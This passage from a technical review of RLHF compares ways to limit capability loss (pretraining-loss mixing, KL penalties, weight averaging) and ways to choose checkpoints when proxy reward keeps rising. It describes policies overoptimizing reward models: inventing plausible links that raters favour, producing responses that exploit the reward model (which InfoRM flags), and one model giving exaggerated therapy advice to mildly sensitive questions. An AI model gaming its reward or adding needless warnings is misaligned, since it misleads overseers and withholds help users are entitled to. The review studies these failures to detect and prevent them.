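where H, the entropy of the text, does not depend on the policy. Maximising this average therefore minimises a KL divergence. But the divergence is measured on pretraining text instead of customers' prompts, and from the text itself instead of from a reference model. That second difference lets the term repair earlier damage. A KL penalty can at best return the policy to its reference.

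The two methods also measure divergence in different directions. The KL penalty averages over the policy's text, so it penalizes the policy only slightly for no longer writing something, while the pretraining loss averages over the original text. Suppose a certain kind of continuation makes up 1% of the original text, and training cuts its probability to 0.01%. The divergence is 0.0095 nats averaged over the policy's text and 0.036 nats averaged over the original text. As the probability falls to zero, the first figure levels off at 0.010 and the second grows without limit. Forgetting mostly involves things the model no longer does, so averaging over the original text is better suited to preventing it.

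A bias test in the InstructGPT paper, CrowS-Pairs, gives some indirect evidence that the pretraining term mainly restores behaviour on ordinary text. The test has 1,508 pairs of similar sentences, such as two that differ only in a person's name, and measures how evenly a model divides its probability between the two sentences in each pair. A score of 1 bit means an even split.

| Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
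|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences alone | 0.410 | 0.326 | 0.413 |
| After an instruction to be respectful | 0.362 | 0.270 | 0.243 |

The pretraining term brought the 175-billion-parameter model almost exactly back to GPT-3 on plain sentences, but not when an instruction came first. The two smaller models showed the same pattern. This may also help explain why labellers still approved of PPO-ptx, since customers' prompts are mostly instructions and the effects of reinforcement learning survived on those.

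### Does the text have to resemble the ability?

More recent work supports the idea that the choice of inputs matters, but suggests that the inputs need not closely resemble the tasks that use the abilities at risk. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on one task at a time, such as answering questions from medical books, and then tested them on ten other benchmarks. With a KL penalty on the task's own prompts, the score on one benchmark fell by 36% in the worst case.

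Their alternative, content-free anchoring, runs the original model on 1,280 sequences of random tokens and saves a summary of its predictions. During training, it penalises the policy when its predictions on those sequences differ from the original model's. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the worst fall on any benchmark was 9.1%. With enough sequences, random tokens protected the models at least as well as a curated set of real examples.

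If this carries over to RLHF, pretraining text might protect translation even when few of the passages contain French, because it would still test the model's behaviour on inputs other than the training prompts. According to the paper's theory, random inputs can prevent accidental damage to unrelated abilities, but the inputs need relevant content when the new task directly conflicts with a similar old one.

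The comparison with InstructGPT is loose for several reasons. The method compares predictions using a measure that treats words with similar meanings as close. It did better with this measure than with KL divergence, so the inputs do not explain all of its advantage. Kumar and colleagues also did not test PPO-ptx, and the four text-only models they tried forgot far less than the others.

*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that forgetting follows a single curve when plotted against KL divergence, even across different training methods. This fits less easily with the two-weight example, because if the pattern held everywhere, the two models in that example would have forgotten equally, since their divergence is equal.

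### What the pretraining term costs

OpenAI used eight pretraining examples per episode, or about two million over a full run, and training took about twice as long as without them.

The team also varied the number of pretraining examples per episode while keeping γ fixed. With four, the model often became steadily worse at predicting pretraining text, even while training on it. With 32, early results suggested better human ratings, but training took several times as long. More examples help because they make the gradient less noisy. Going from eight to 32 halves the noise if the examples are independent. Raising γ doesn't have this effect because it scales up the noise along with the useful part of the gradient.

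Mixing in pretraining data adds little computation compared with the model's original training. Training the 175-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3's original training. If pretraining text accounted for half of the 60, it added less than 1% to the total.

The loss of truthfulness is harder to dismiss. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, many of which invite a common misconception. The next table shows the share of answers that were both truthful and informative when the prompt contained six example questions and answers. Models trained for the purpose judged the answers.

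| Parameters | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 0.193 | 0.524 | 0.285 |
| 6 billion | 0.186 | 0.574 | 0.464 |
| 175 billion | 0.251 | 0.752 | 0.689 |

The pretraining term undid most of the smallest model's improvement, but only about an eighth of the largest one's. The team also tested two prompts that told the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain. Across all three prompts and all three model sizes, PPO beat PPO-ptx in seven of nine cases. In the two exceptions, PPO's answers were more often truthful but less often informative, probably because it replied "I have no comment" so often.

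A likely reason is that pretraining text repeats the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for, so training on it brings them back along with the useful abilities. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering the pretraining text as one way to reduce harmful outputs, but they did not try it. Filtering might also reduce these misconceptions.

Labellers liked the two methods' answers about equally overall, but PPO-ptx did slightly worse at larger model sizes on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

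### Later use

Other developers adopted the idea but changed both the data and the weight. The main accounts are in the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023), the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) and the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025). *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) also includes a pretraining loss in PPO-max, its recipe for stable training, to reduce the alignment tax.

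| Model | Weight on the added loss | Data | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 27.8 | GPT-3's pretraining text, eight examples per episode | Losses on public benchmarks |
| Qwen | Not given | Pretraining text, far more than the PPO data | Alignment tax |
| InternLM2 | 0.5 | Pretraining text, about half as much as the PPO data | Catastrophic forgetting |
| ChatGLM | Not given | A small set of human-annotated prompts and responses for particular tasks | Lost skills, such as writing valid JSON |
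| Kimi K2 | Not given | Hand-selected, high-quality samples | Forgetting valuable data and overfitting to the training tasks |

The weights of 27.8 and 0.5 are not directly comparable, because their effect depends on the scale of the rewards and on how each team averages its losses. The amounts of data are easier to compare. The Qwen team considered it essential to use much more pretraining data than PPO data, while the InternLM2 team used about half as much pretraining data as PPO data.

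InternLM2's scores nevertheless changed little during reinforcement learning. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 63.8 to 63.7, and the translation score from 15.5 to 15.2. The score on a Chinese mathematics test fell more, from 43.1 to 38.0. The report includes no run without the pretraining loss, so the KL penalty (β = 0.01), the low learning rate of 10⁻⁶ or something else in the training setup could equally explain the stability. The team also kept long books and code files in the training mix at this stage so that the model could still handle long documents.

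Qwen's developers partly contradict the InstructGPT result. They found the KL penalty strong enough to prevent losses on common sense and reading comprehension, with only code and mathematics as exceptions, whereas OpenAI found it inadequate for reading comprehension. Qwen's β was 0.04, twice InstructGPT's, but OpenAI tried values up to 2, so the larger coefficient alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The Qwen team limited the claim to their reward model and published no scores from the comparison, so OpenAI's result is better documented. Both teams found that the weight on the pretraining loss needs tuning, because too much interferes with learning from the reward and too little has hardly any effect.

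RLHF caused narrower problems in ChatGLM. The model introduced itself as ChatGLM after supervised fine-tuning, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant" and sometimes produced invalid JSON, a data format that other programs read. Its developers already used a KL penalty, and they added a next-word loss on human-annotated examples of specific tasks. General web text would be a poor way to teach a model its own name, so the best data for the extra loss depends on which behaviour the developer wants to keep.

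Moonshot AI also chose curated samples for Kimi K2. Its reinforcement learning objective penalises movement away from the previous version of the policy, not from a fixed reference, so small changes can accumulate. The added loss on the curated samples gives training a fixed target. The K2 report credits this loss with a substantial improvement across a wider range of domains, but gives no figures for its separate effect.

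The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes no such loss in its account of reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that Moonshot AI dropped it, because K2's printed formula also omitted it and only the accompanying text mentioned it. Still, dropping it would fit Lambert's observation that extra terms of this kind often appear in one model and disappear from the next, while the KL penalty remains in most RLHF systems as of 2026. Convenience may be part of the reason, since Kumar and colleagues consider mixing in pretraining text effective but note that it requires a complex system for supplying the data during training.

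## Is lost capability simply a matter of how far the model has moved?

How far the model has moved only partly explains lost capability. When runs train on similar data, those that move further on the training task tend to forget more, which suggests that any setting that limits KL divergence also limits the alignment tax. The rival view is that the tax depends on which kinds of text the model still treats much as it did before training, so two policies with equal divergence on the training prompts can keep very different amounts of old ability. The evidence supports treating divergence on the training task as a warning sign, but it doesn't show that limiting this divergence is the best way to protect other abilities.

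### Predicting forgetting from the new task

The main evidence for the simple rule comes from *RL's Razor*. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. They compared SFT with reinforcement learning that rewarded success and had no KL penalty. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including HellaSwag and MMLU, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

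SFT and reinforcement learning can both trade old skills for new ones, so the team trained dozens of models. SFT learning rates ran from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes from 16 to 128, while reinforcement learning used rates from 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵. For each method, the team fitted a curve through the models within two points of the best trade-off. As the new skill improved, old scores barely changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply in mathematics. On chemistry, the SFT trade-off looked the same at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

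The team then searched for a quantity that predicts forgetting, using a small image classifier trained to tell odd digits from even ones and to recognise clothes. Further training on digits alone made it worse at clothes. Across about 500 models and checkpoints per method, KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and SFT and reinforcement learning fell on the same curve. The size of the weight changes explained only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%, which the team attributes to noisier measurements.

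The team measured divergence in the opposite direction from the RLHF penalty. The direction mattered little in the classifier experiment, where divergence measured in the penalty's direction explained 93% of the variance.

A further test deliberately varied the divergence. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so many sets of labels were equally correct. SFT on the correct labels closest to the classifier's existing preferences caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a classifier trained by reinforcement learning matched that classifier on both tasks. Forgetting therefore depended more on the model's final behavior than on the training algorithm.

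Reinforcement learning usually ends up closer to the original model than SFT does because it learns from the model's own answers. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in one style 30% of the time, correctly in another style 10% of the time, and wrongly otherwise. Keeping only its correct answers and rescaling gives 75% and 25%, a divergence from the original of ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, which is the minimum for any policy that is always right. If an expert's demonstrations always use the second style, SFT on them produces a policy that is just as accurate but 2.30 nats away.

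Other studies find a weaker link. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets, so divergence accounts for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. Each divergence was estimated from just 100 examples, and noise may partly explain the weaker correlation. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) also treats divergence in a model's outputs as an incomplete predictor of forgetting. In its experiments on a 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind old abilities than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly.

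### How much of the gap is tuning?

SFT's poor results may be largely due to its settings. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, revisited several published cases of severe forgetting and tried lower learning rates and smaller batches. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on tool use, these changes lowered the score on the new task by 1.0 point but raised the score on the old ones by 9.3 points compared with the original settings. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on MMLU questions, well-tuned SFT matched reinforcement learning on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

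Stopping sooner would not have had the same effect as lowering the learning rate, because the severe forgetting began early in training. The lower learning rate therefore improved the trade-off itself, possibly because smaller steps accumulate less random error on the way to the same result. Nobody has clearly shown the same improvement for RLHF.

Learning from the model's own answers still helped on the hardest task, questions from the US bar exam. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model writes an answer and a copy of the model that has seen the expert's answer corrects it. With settings chosen to maximize the sum of new-task and old-task scores, SFT gained 23.3 points on the new task and lost 9.9 on the old ones, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. The two methods did about equally well on chemistry and tool use.

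These results weaken the claim that SFT causes forgetting because its training answers come from a source other than the model being trained. They don't refute the link between forgetting and KL divergence, since the gentler runs may have ended closer to the starting model.

### Comparing remedies on one plot

For RLHF itself, the most useful comparison is in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), which plots reward against benchmark scores for OpenLLaMA-3B, a model whose pretraining data is public. The researchers first trained the model to follow instructions, then raised its reward by rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer to each prompt that the reward model scored highest. As reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting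 worse, while common-sense scores rose at first and then fell.

| Method | What the team varied | Effect on the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Stopping after 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds | Moves along the run's own curve |
| Penalties on weight changes, LoRA, distillation | Strength of the penalty, or size of the added matrices | Less tax but also less reward |
| KL penalty, with PPO | β of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2 | Less tax, but a worse trade-off than weight averaging |
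| Replay of pretraining text | A quarter to four times as much text as RLHF data | Better than weight averaging on reading, worse on common sense and translation |
| Weight averaging | Share of the weights from before and after RLHF | Better than nearly all the methods above |
| Weight averaging by layer | Separate shares for three groups of layers | Better still |

Weight averaging gave the clearest improvement and is also the simplest of these methods. It sets each weight to a value between its values before and after RLHF. A developer can do this after training and try many mixing ratios without retraining.

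The KL penalty result is weaker evidence about early stopping, because the PPO test compared the penalty only with averaging. The test also covered a narrow range of β. PPO runs with β below 0.05 collapsed before reaching their best reward, although OpenAI had trained InstructGPT successfully at 0.02.

Replay is the closest of these methods to PPO-ptx, so its mixed result is surprising given InstructGPT's recovery on translation. Lin and colleagues suggest that the replayed text covered too little of the pretraining data. Even at the highest setting, they replayed only 1.6 billion of 1.2 trillion tokens, or about 0.13%. That may be part of the explanation, but Kumar and colleagues' success with random tokens suggests that broad coverage isn't always necessary. The InstructGPT team also never tried weight averaging, which might have worked better than replay there too.

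The reason averaging works is less clear. In the two-weight example from the previous section, averaging the models before and after reward training would halve both changes, just as the KL penalty did, so the benefit must come from something the example leaves out. Lin and colleagues argue that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, so an average can use both sets and is less likely to fail when some features are misleading. In support, they found that averaging only the first eight of the model's 26 layers, where tasks probably share the most features, improved both reward and benchmark scores.

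The reward on these plots comes from a reward model, so a better curve could partly reflect overoptimization. A separate check used GPT-4 as the judge instead. For Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, averaging by layer slightly raised the win rate (from 8.1% to 9.3%), the reading score (from 37.5 to 38.9) and the translation score (from 36.6 to 37.2).

Averaging can also happen during training. In *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023) keep a running average of the policy's weights. They periodically replace the policy with this average, then restart the average from the initial model. Reference resets, by contrast, leave the current policy unchanged. Elastic Reset achieved higher reward with less drift than competing methods on film-review sentiment with GPT-2, and it reduced the alignment tax of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained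 to answer technical questions. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, a moving average based on this work performed worse than averaging once at the end.

### Do the two positions conflict?

These findings concern divergence on different text, so they conflict less than they seem to. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task because nobody can list everything a large model knows how to do. This works as long as models that move further on the new task also move further elsewhere, as they did in the team's runs. They took models with similar accuracy on the new task and compared each with the original model on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score that is 1 when two models represent the text in the same way. The model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94, and the SFT model scored 0.56.

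None of those runs mixed in old data, though, so the correlation among them cannot show what happens once a developer adds it. Old data is meant to separate the two kinds of movement. In the two-weight example, two policies moved equally far on the customer's prompt, but only one got worse at translation. InstructGPT's two coefficient sweeps give some reason to think the correlation would weaken with old data.

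Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) support the second position more directly in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama chat model to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and penalised its KL divergence from the original model on general text. The penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on three knowledge benchmarks, and the model still learned Verilog. The model could even supply the general text itself, because it wrote passages resembling its pretraining data when given only the marker that opens a document.

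The form of the penalty mattered when the text came from another developer's pretraining set. The KL penalty still worked, but an ordinary next-word loss, the kind PPO-ptx uses, caused more forgetting than no protection. Marek and colleagues think the next-word loss pulled the model towards unfamiliar text, whereas a KL penalty only penalizes changes in the model's predictions. OpenAI avoided this problem because it had GPT-3's own training data, but developers working with someone else's model often won't have the original data.

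Keeping a model close to its original behavior on old text also has a limit. Training a model with only 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens left it little spare capacity. It could then improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, whatever the penalty setting. A model of the same size with less pretraining could learn Spanish without that loss. Most of these experiments used models with no more than 46 million parameters, so they don't show how close today's large models are to the limit.

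The measured tax also depends on which earlier model is used as the baseline. Shenfeld and colleagues and Lin and colleagues measured losses from models that had already learned to follow instructions, so their figures leave out any damage from that earlier stage. The InstructGPT paper compared its final models with GPT-3, so its figures include that damage. The same run can therefore have a small tax relative to the instruction-following model and a large one relative to the original model.

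A fair test would be to train one model with PPO and another with PPO-ptx, then compare checkpoints with equal KL divergence on the training prompts. If lost capability depended only on distance on those prompts, both checkpoints would have lost the same amount.

### The tax in a recent model

Most of the loss can come before reinforcement learning begins. Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model*, tested three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on 18 tasks: the pretrained model (Llama 3.1), the version after supervised fine-tuning, and the final version after alignment and reinforcement learning. The final version did better than the pretrained one on 13 tasks and worse on five:

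| Task | Pretrained | After SFT | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer when unsure | 62.9 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| Variety in film reviews | 13.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| Randomness of chosen numbers (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Hard reasoning problems (BIG-Bench Hard) | 38.1 | 26.7 | 35.2 |
| Graph problems in words | 44.5 | 38.3 | 41.8 |

In all five cases, supervised fine-tuning caused most or all of the loss. Later training reversed part of the loss on three tasks and increased it on the other two. The two reasoning results are unexpected because Feng and colleagues had put both tasks in the group where they expected the pretrained model to be weaker.

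Comparing only the first and last versions hides some of the losses from later stages. The score on a safety test rose from 11.9 to 64.0 with supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 53.1. Seven of the 18 scores fell between the second version and the third.

Some of the 13 gains may reflect changes in answer format more than in ability. The pretrained model scored 5.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, where guessing should give about 10%, so it must often have failed to produce a usable answer. The three versions also come from a single training pipeline, so we can't tell from them how much a different β or learning rate would have changed the result.

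The older versions remained useful, since on 16 of the 18 tasks at least one way of combining the three models did better than any one of them alone. In the team's own method, a small model selects which version writes each stretch of about 50 tokens. This recovers some of the lost abilities without changing the training, but the developer has to keep all three models running.

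## How is a checkpoint chosen when the proxy reward keeps rising?

Developers cannot use the proxy reward to choose the best checkpoint, because it keeps rising after gold reward has peaked. They need a measure that training does not maximise. Human ratings are the most direct option and the most expensive. A second reward model, a KL limit or an automatic alarm costs much less but can miss problems that people would notice, so it makes sense to use these methods to shortlist checkpoints and then have people rate the shortlist.

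Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward rises roughly in line with the square root of KL divergence, so its curve looks much the same before and after true reward peaks and does not show when to stop. Testing on new prompts does not solve this if the same reward model scores them. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) describes guarding against overoptimization in PPO by testing a checkpoint on validation data every 200 steps and keeping the one with the best reward score. If that score comes from the reward model used in training, this method will detect a run that collapses, but it will usually select a checkpoint from well past the peak in true reward.

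A reward model's scores are more reliable for models that were not trained against it. Ouyang and colleagues used their reward model to select the SFT model that served as a baseline for InstructGPT. The SFT model's validation loss began to worsen after one pass over the demonstrations, but further passes improved both its reward model score and its human ratings. The team also used the reward model to choose between versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on public collections of language tasks. They relied on human judgment for the PPO models, which had been trained against the reward model.

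### Human ratings

OpenAI chose InstructGPT's learning rate and checkpoint together, based on labellers' ratings of overall quality on a scale from 1 to 7. Using the same labellers to train the reward model and judge the policy could hide a bias peculiar to them. OpenAI checked for this with a separate group who had supplied no training data. This group ranked the models in much the same way, so the improvement was not specific to the original labellers' tastes.

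*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a stricter version. Anthropic's researchers saved snapshots throughout a run and had crowdworkers talk to two at once, choosing the better reply at each turn. They used these choices to calculate an Elo score, as used in chess, for every snapshot. This measures quality over the whole run, but the researchers considered it slow and expensive.

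Raters also miss errors. Anthropic's crowdworkers did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that did not work. The researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. A checkpoint that invents convincing links could therefore win a human comparison, and collecting more ratings from the same people would only increase confidence in the wrong result.

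### A second reward model

As a cheaper check, the Anthropic team split their comparison data in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained policies against one model and used the other only for scoring. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy a higher average score than the other model.

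Only differences between a reward model's scores are meaningful, so scores from two models can't be compared directly. The team therefore scored a fixed set of several thousand examples with each model and subtracted that model's average on the set from its scores before comparing them.

When the two reward models' scores start to diverge, that is a warning, but the best checkpoint may come later. Suppose the policy's gain is 2.0 on the training reward model and 1.8 on a second one, and later 3.0 and 2.2. The gap has grown from 0.2 to 0.8, but the second score is still rising. A developer who trusts the second model should wait until its score peaks, and use the gap to decide when to start paying for human ratings.

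Splitting the data makes both reward models slightly worse. A formula the team fitted to their helpfulness data implies that halving the data lowers a reward model's accuracy by at most about one percentage point. A larger reward model can make up for some of this loss. In the same experiments, larger reward models were harder to exploit, and policies trained against small ones eventually scored poorly with a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Checking a policy with a larger reward model than the one it trained against is therefore useful.

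The split test can reveal errors caused by the particular sample of comparisons, but it cannot detect mistakes that both reward models share, such as those that come from how people made the comparisons. The team warned about this, and the broken links show how it could happen. If crowdworkers preferred such links throughout the data, both reward models would learn that preference, and the policy could learn to invent links while the two scores still agreed.

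### Held-out prompts and several judges

Meta used held-out prompts to decide when to stop training its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations of 512 episodes each, or roughly 100,000 to 200,000 episodes in total. An iteration took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model, so 100 extra iterations would take about nine hours.

Meta first compared successive versions of its models using its own latest reward models, the cheapest method. As a check, the team also scored the versions with a more general reward model trained on public data, and saw no sign that the two kinds of score were diverging. They thought that regularly retraining the reward models on new comparisons might have helped prevent this. Human raters then evaluated the major versions.

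The size of Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT depended on the judge. Meta's reward models gave it a larger lead than GPT-4 did, although GPT-4 still gave the latest version a win rate above 60%. The lead almost disappeared in a separate human evaluation of about 4,000 prompts, where the largest model won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. The human evaluation used different prompts, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

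Human raters also agree least when the models they compare are close in quality. Meta's raters scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, with the lower scores for similar models. Neighbouring checkpoints from one run are usually similar, so they are among the hardest models for raters to compare.

A general quality score can also hide the loss of a particular skill. The third RLHF version of Llama 2 was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems, which the team discovered by reading its answers. That version had trained only on answers sampled from the previous one. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data fixed the problem.

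AI judges have known weaknesses too. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, recalls a 7-billion-parameter model that appeared to beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, but was not competitive with leading models in real use. Long answers had inflated scores so much that the benchmark's developers added a correction for length. With this problem in mind, the developers of Olmo 3, an open model, passed over the checkpoints that did best on AI-judged chat benchmarks and released one with higher scores in mathematics, coding and reasoning.

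Even held-out prompts can differ from real conversations. During Anthropic's training runs, the reward model's scores on held-out prompts predicted much larger Elo gains than crowdworkers' choices showed. Part of this gap came from the prompts. The policy wrote only the last reply in a conversation that other models had begun, whereas with crowdworkers it took part in the whole conversation. When the team scored the crowdworker conversations instead, a significant part of the gap disappeared.

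### Limits set in advance

The simplest rule is a fixed KL budget, which ends training when the policy is a given number of nats from the reference policy. This requires no judge during the run, but the developer needs a way to set the budget. The formula for the peak requires constants measured with a gold reward, and the rule based on the amount of comparison data describes how the budget should grow but doesn't give its exact size.

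*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* describes a practical way to find a limit. The researchers trained PPO policies without a KL penalty, plotted their scores against a gold model, and noted where quality began to fall. They repeated this several times and kept the most conservative limit. Because the method requires several complete runs and a gold model, it is only worthwhile if the limit can be reused, and a new reward model may need a new limit.

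A single limit works less well when training combines several rewards, because the policy can overoptimize one while barely improving on another. Anthropic encountered this with helpfulness and harmlessness. At one stage, its models answered any slightly sensitive question with the same exaggerated advice, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. The policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range in the comparison data, where the reward model had few examples to learn from, while its helpfulness scores were still well within the normal range. Stopping sooner would have limited the exaggerated advice but left the model even less helpful. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

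*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh et al., 2023) sets a limit for each reward, beyond which a higher score no longer means better quality, and adjusts the weights on the rewards during training. For example, if reward A is useful up to a score of 3 and reward B up to 5, the weight on A falls when the policy reaches 3, so that A's score stops rising, while B keeps enough weight to continue towards 5. The policy can settle near both limits, so the choice of stopping time matters less.

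The limits are difficult to find because they depend on each other. Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between the rewards significantly changed the limits, so testing each reward alone can give the wrong values. They also developed a way to search for the limits within a single run instead of using many separate runs. The search still needs a measure of quality other than the rewards.

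### Automatic warnings

Some methods track warning signs during training, such as the size of the gradient and a growing number of responses unlike anything the SFT model would write.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) introduces InfoRM, a reward model that makes it easier to spot responses that exploit it. InfoRM compresses each response into a short list of numbers, and its training favours information that predicts human preferences. Across four language models and 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model lay far from the SFT model's responses in this compressed space.

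The team measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the SFT responses normally vary in each direction. Suppose the space has two independent directions, in which those responses have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A response one unit from the average in the first direction has a distance of 1, which is unremarkable, but one unit in the second direction gives a distance of 10. If the SFT responses follow a normal distribution, only 1% of them should have a distance above about 3.03. The warning index is the share of the policy's responses beyond such a cutoff. A value near 1% is normal, while a steady rise suggests that the policy has started exploiting the reward model.

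An earlier version of the work, *InfoRM* (2024), grouped the policy's responses into clusters and computed an index from each cluster's distance to the nearest SFT response. The index jumped when outliers appeared. It can also monitor a policy that trains against a different reward model, but the developer still has to train InfoRM to compute the index.

Neither index measures quality directly. A response can be unusual because it is much better than anything the SFT model produced, and a recurring flaw that the SFT model already had will not stand out. Because GPT-4 labelled the examples, the evidence covers only the kinds of exploitation GPT-4 can detect. A sudden rise in either index is a good reason to read the responses, but a low value does not prove they are good.

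Tracking how fast KL divergence and reward change takes even less computation. *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this to abandon unpromising settings early. Its search method, JF-HPO, ends a trial if, for five steps in a row, KL divergence grows by more than 15% per step, the training reward falls by more than 10% per step, or the training reward stays at zero. In a 48-hour search, removing these rules lowered the final accuracy on a mathematics test from 88.2% to 86.4%, probably because the search had time to try fewer settings.

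This rule can detect instability but not overoptimization. Growth of 15% per step for five steps doubles the KL divergence, which is a sign of instability. But if divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, it rises by only about 2% at step 100 and by less at every later step. Such a run could continue far past its peak in true reward without triggering the rule. Its proxy reward would still be rising, so the reward rule would not stop it either.

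*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, June 2026) uses an evaluation score to decide when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. It is designed for cloud services where many customers' training jobs share the same processors. When a job's score falls k times in a row, EvalStop ends the job, keeps its best checkpoint and frees the processors. The default for RLHF is k = 2.

The team tested EvalStop in a simulator with 200 jobs, about 80% of them RLHF runs. In 60% of the RLHF runs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the other 40%, it kept improving. The next table compares EvalStop with simpler rules. Precision is the share of stopped runs that were overoptimizing, and recall is the share of overoptimizing runs that the rule stopped.

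| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | Computing time spent after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 34.5% |
| Stop every RLHF run at 65% | 57.1% | 100% | 19.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 32.4% |
| EvalStop, k = 2 | 98.3% | 99.3% | 26.9% |

EvalStop saved 9.9% of the planned computing time. Its reported false-positive rate was 1.5%, but this seems to count other kinds of training job among the healthy ones. For healthy RLHF runs alone, the published figures imply a rate of about 2.3%, which is still low.

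The savings were modest because evaluations came only once every 15% of a run, so many runs were nearly over by the time their scores had fallen twice. Evaluating every 5% raised the saving to 24.1%, while evaluating every 30% reduced it to 0.7%. Lowering k to 1 made the rule stop 127 jobs instead of 93, but these included more healthy ones. With k = 4, it stopped only two jobs.

All these results come from simulated runs, and the high precision depends on the shape of their curves. Each run either improved throughout or fell clearly after a peak, whereas real quality is often nearly flat around its peak. On a plateau, three scores that differ only through independent noise will be in falling order one time in six, and the chance of at least one such sequence in ten evaluations is about 77%. Stopping on a true plateau does little harm, but the same noise could end a run that was still slowly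 improving. In the simulator, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0.01 to 0.12 reduced precision from 100% to 81% and recall from 100% to 70%.

Zhang and colleagues think the main missing evidence is tests on records of real training runs. EvalStop also treats the evaluation score as a true measure of quality. If the score comes from a reading test, for example, it might fall because of the alignment tax even though people still prefer the answers from later checkpoints.

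### Why the winner looks better than it is

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores exaggerates the winner's quality. Suppose a developer compares ten checkpoints with the current model, using 400 comparisons for each, and all ten are exactly as good as the current model. Each true win rate is 50%, and the standard error of each measurement is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

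If ten checkpoints all have a true win rate of 50%, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of about 2.5 percentage points, the checkpoint that scores highest will have a measured win rate of about 53.8% on average, even though it is no better than the others. This is because the highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With 100 checkpoints, the expected overestimate would rise from 3.8 to 6.3 points.

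The errors may not be independent. If every checkpoint answers the same 400 prompts, an unusually easy set will raise all the scores together without changing their ranking. If half the variance is shared, the exaggeration falls to about 2.7 points. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint is an easy way to reduce the exaggeration, but does not eliminate it.

Noise can also lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one checkpoint has a true win rate of 58% and another 61%. With 400 independent comparisons each, the worse one will come out ahead about one time in five. With 2,500 each, this happens only about 2% of the time. Choosing the wrong one of two neighbouring checkpoints does little harm, because quality changes little near the peak. The exaggerated score matters more, since a developer may use it to decide whether to replace the current model.

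A developer can remove the selection bias by testing the winning checkpoint again on new prompts with new judgements, and reporting only the second result. Instead of dividing all 4,000 comparisons among the ten checkpoints above, the developer could use 150 on each and keep the other 2,500 for the winner. The first round would be less precise, with a standard error of about 4 points, but it would still rule out checkpoints clearly past their peak. The final estimate would have a standard error of 1 point.

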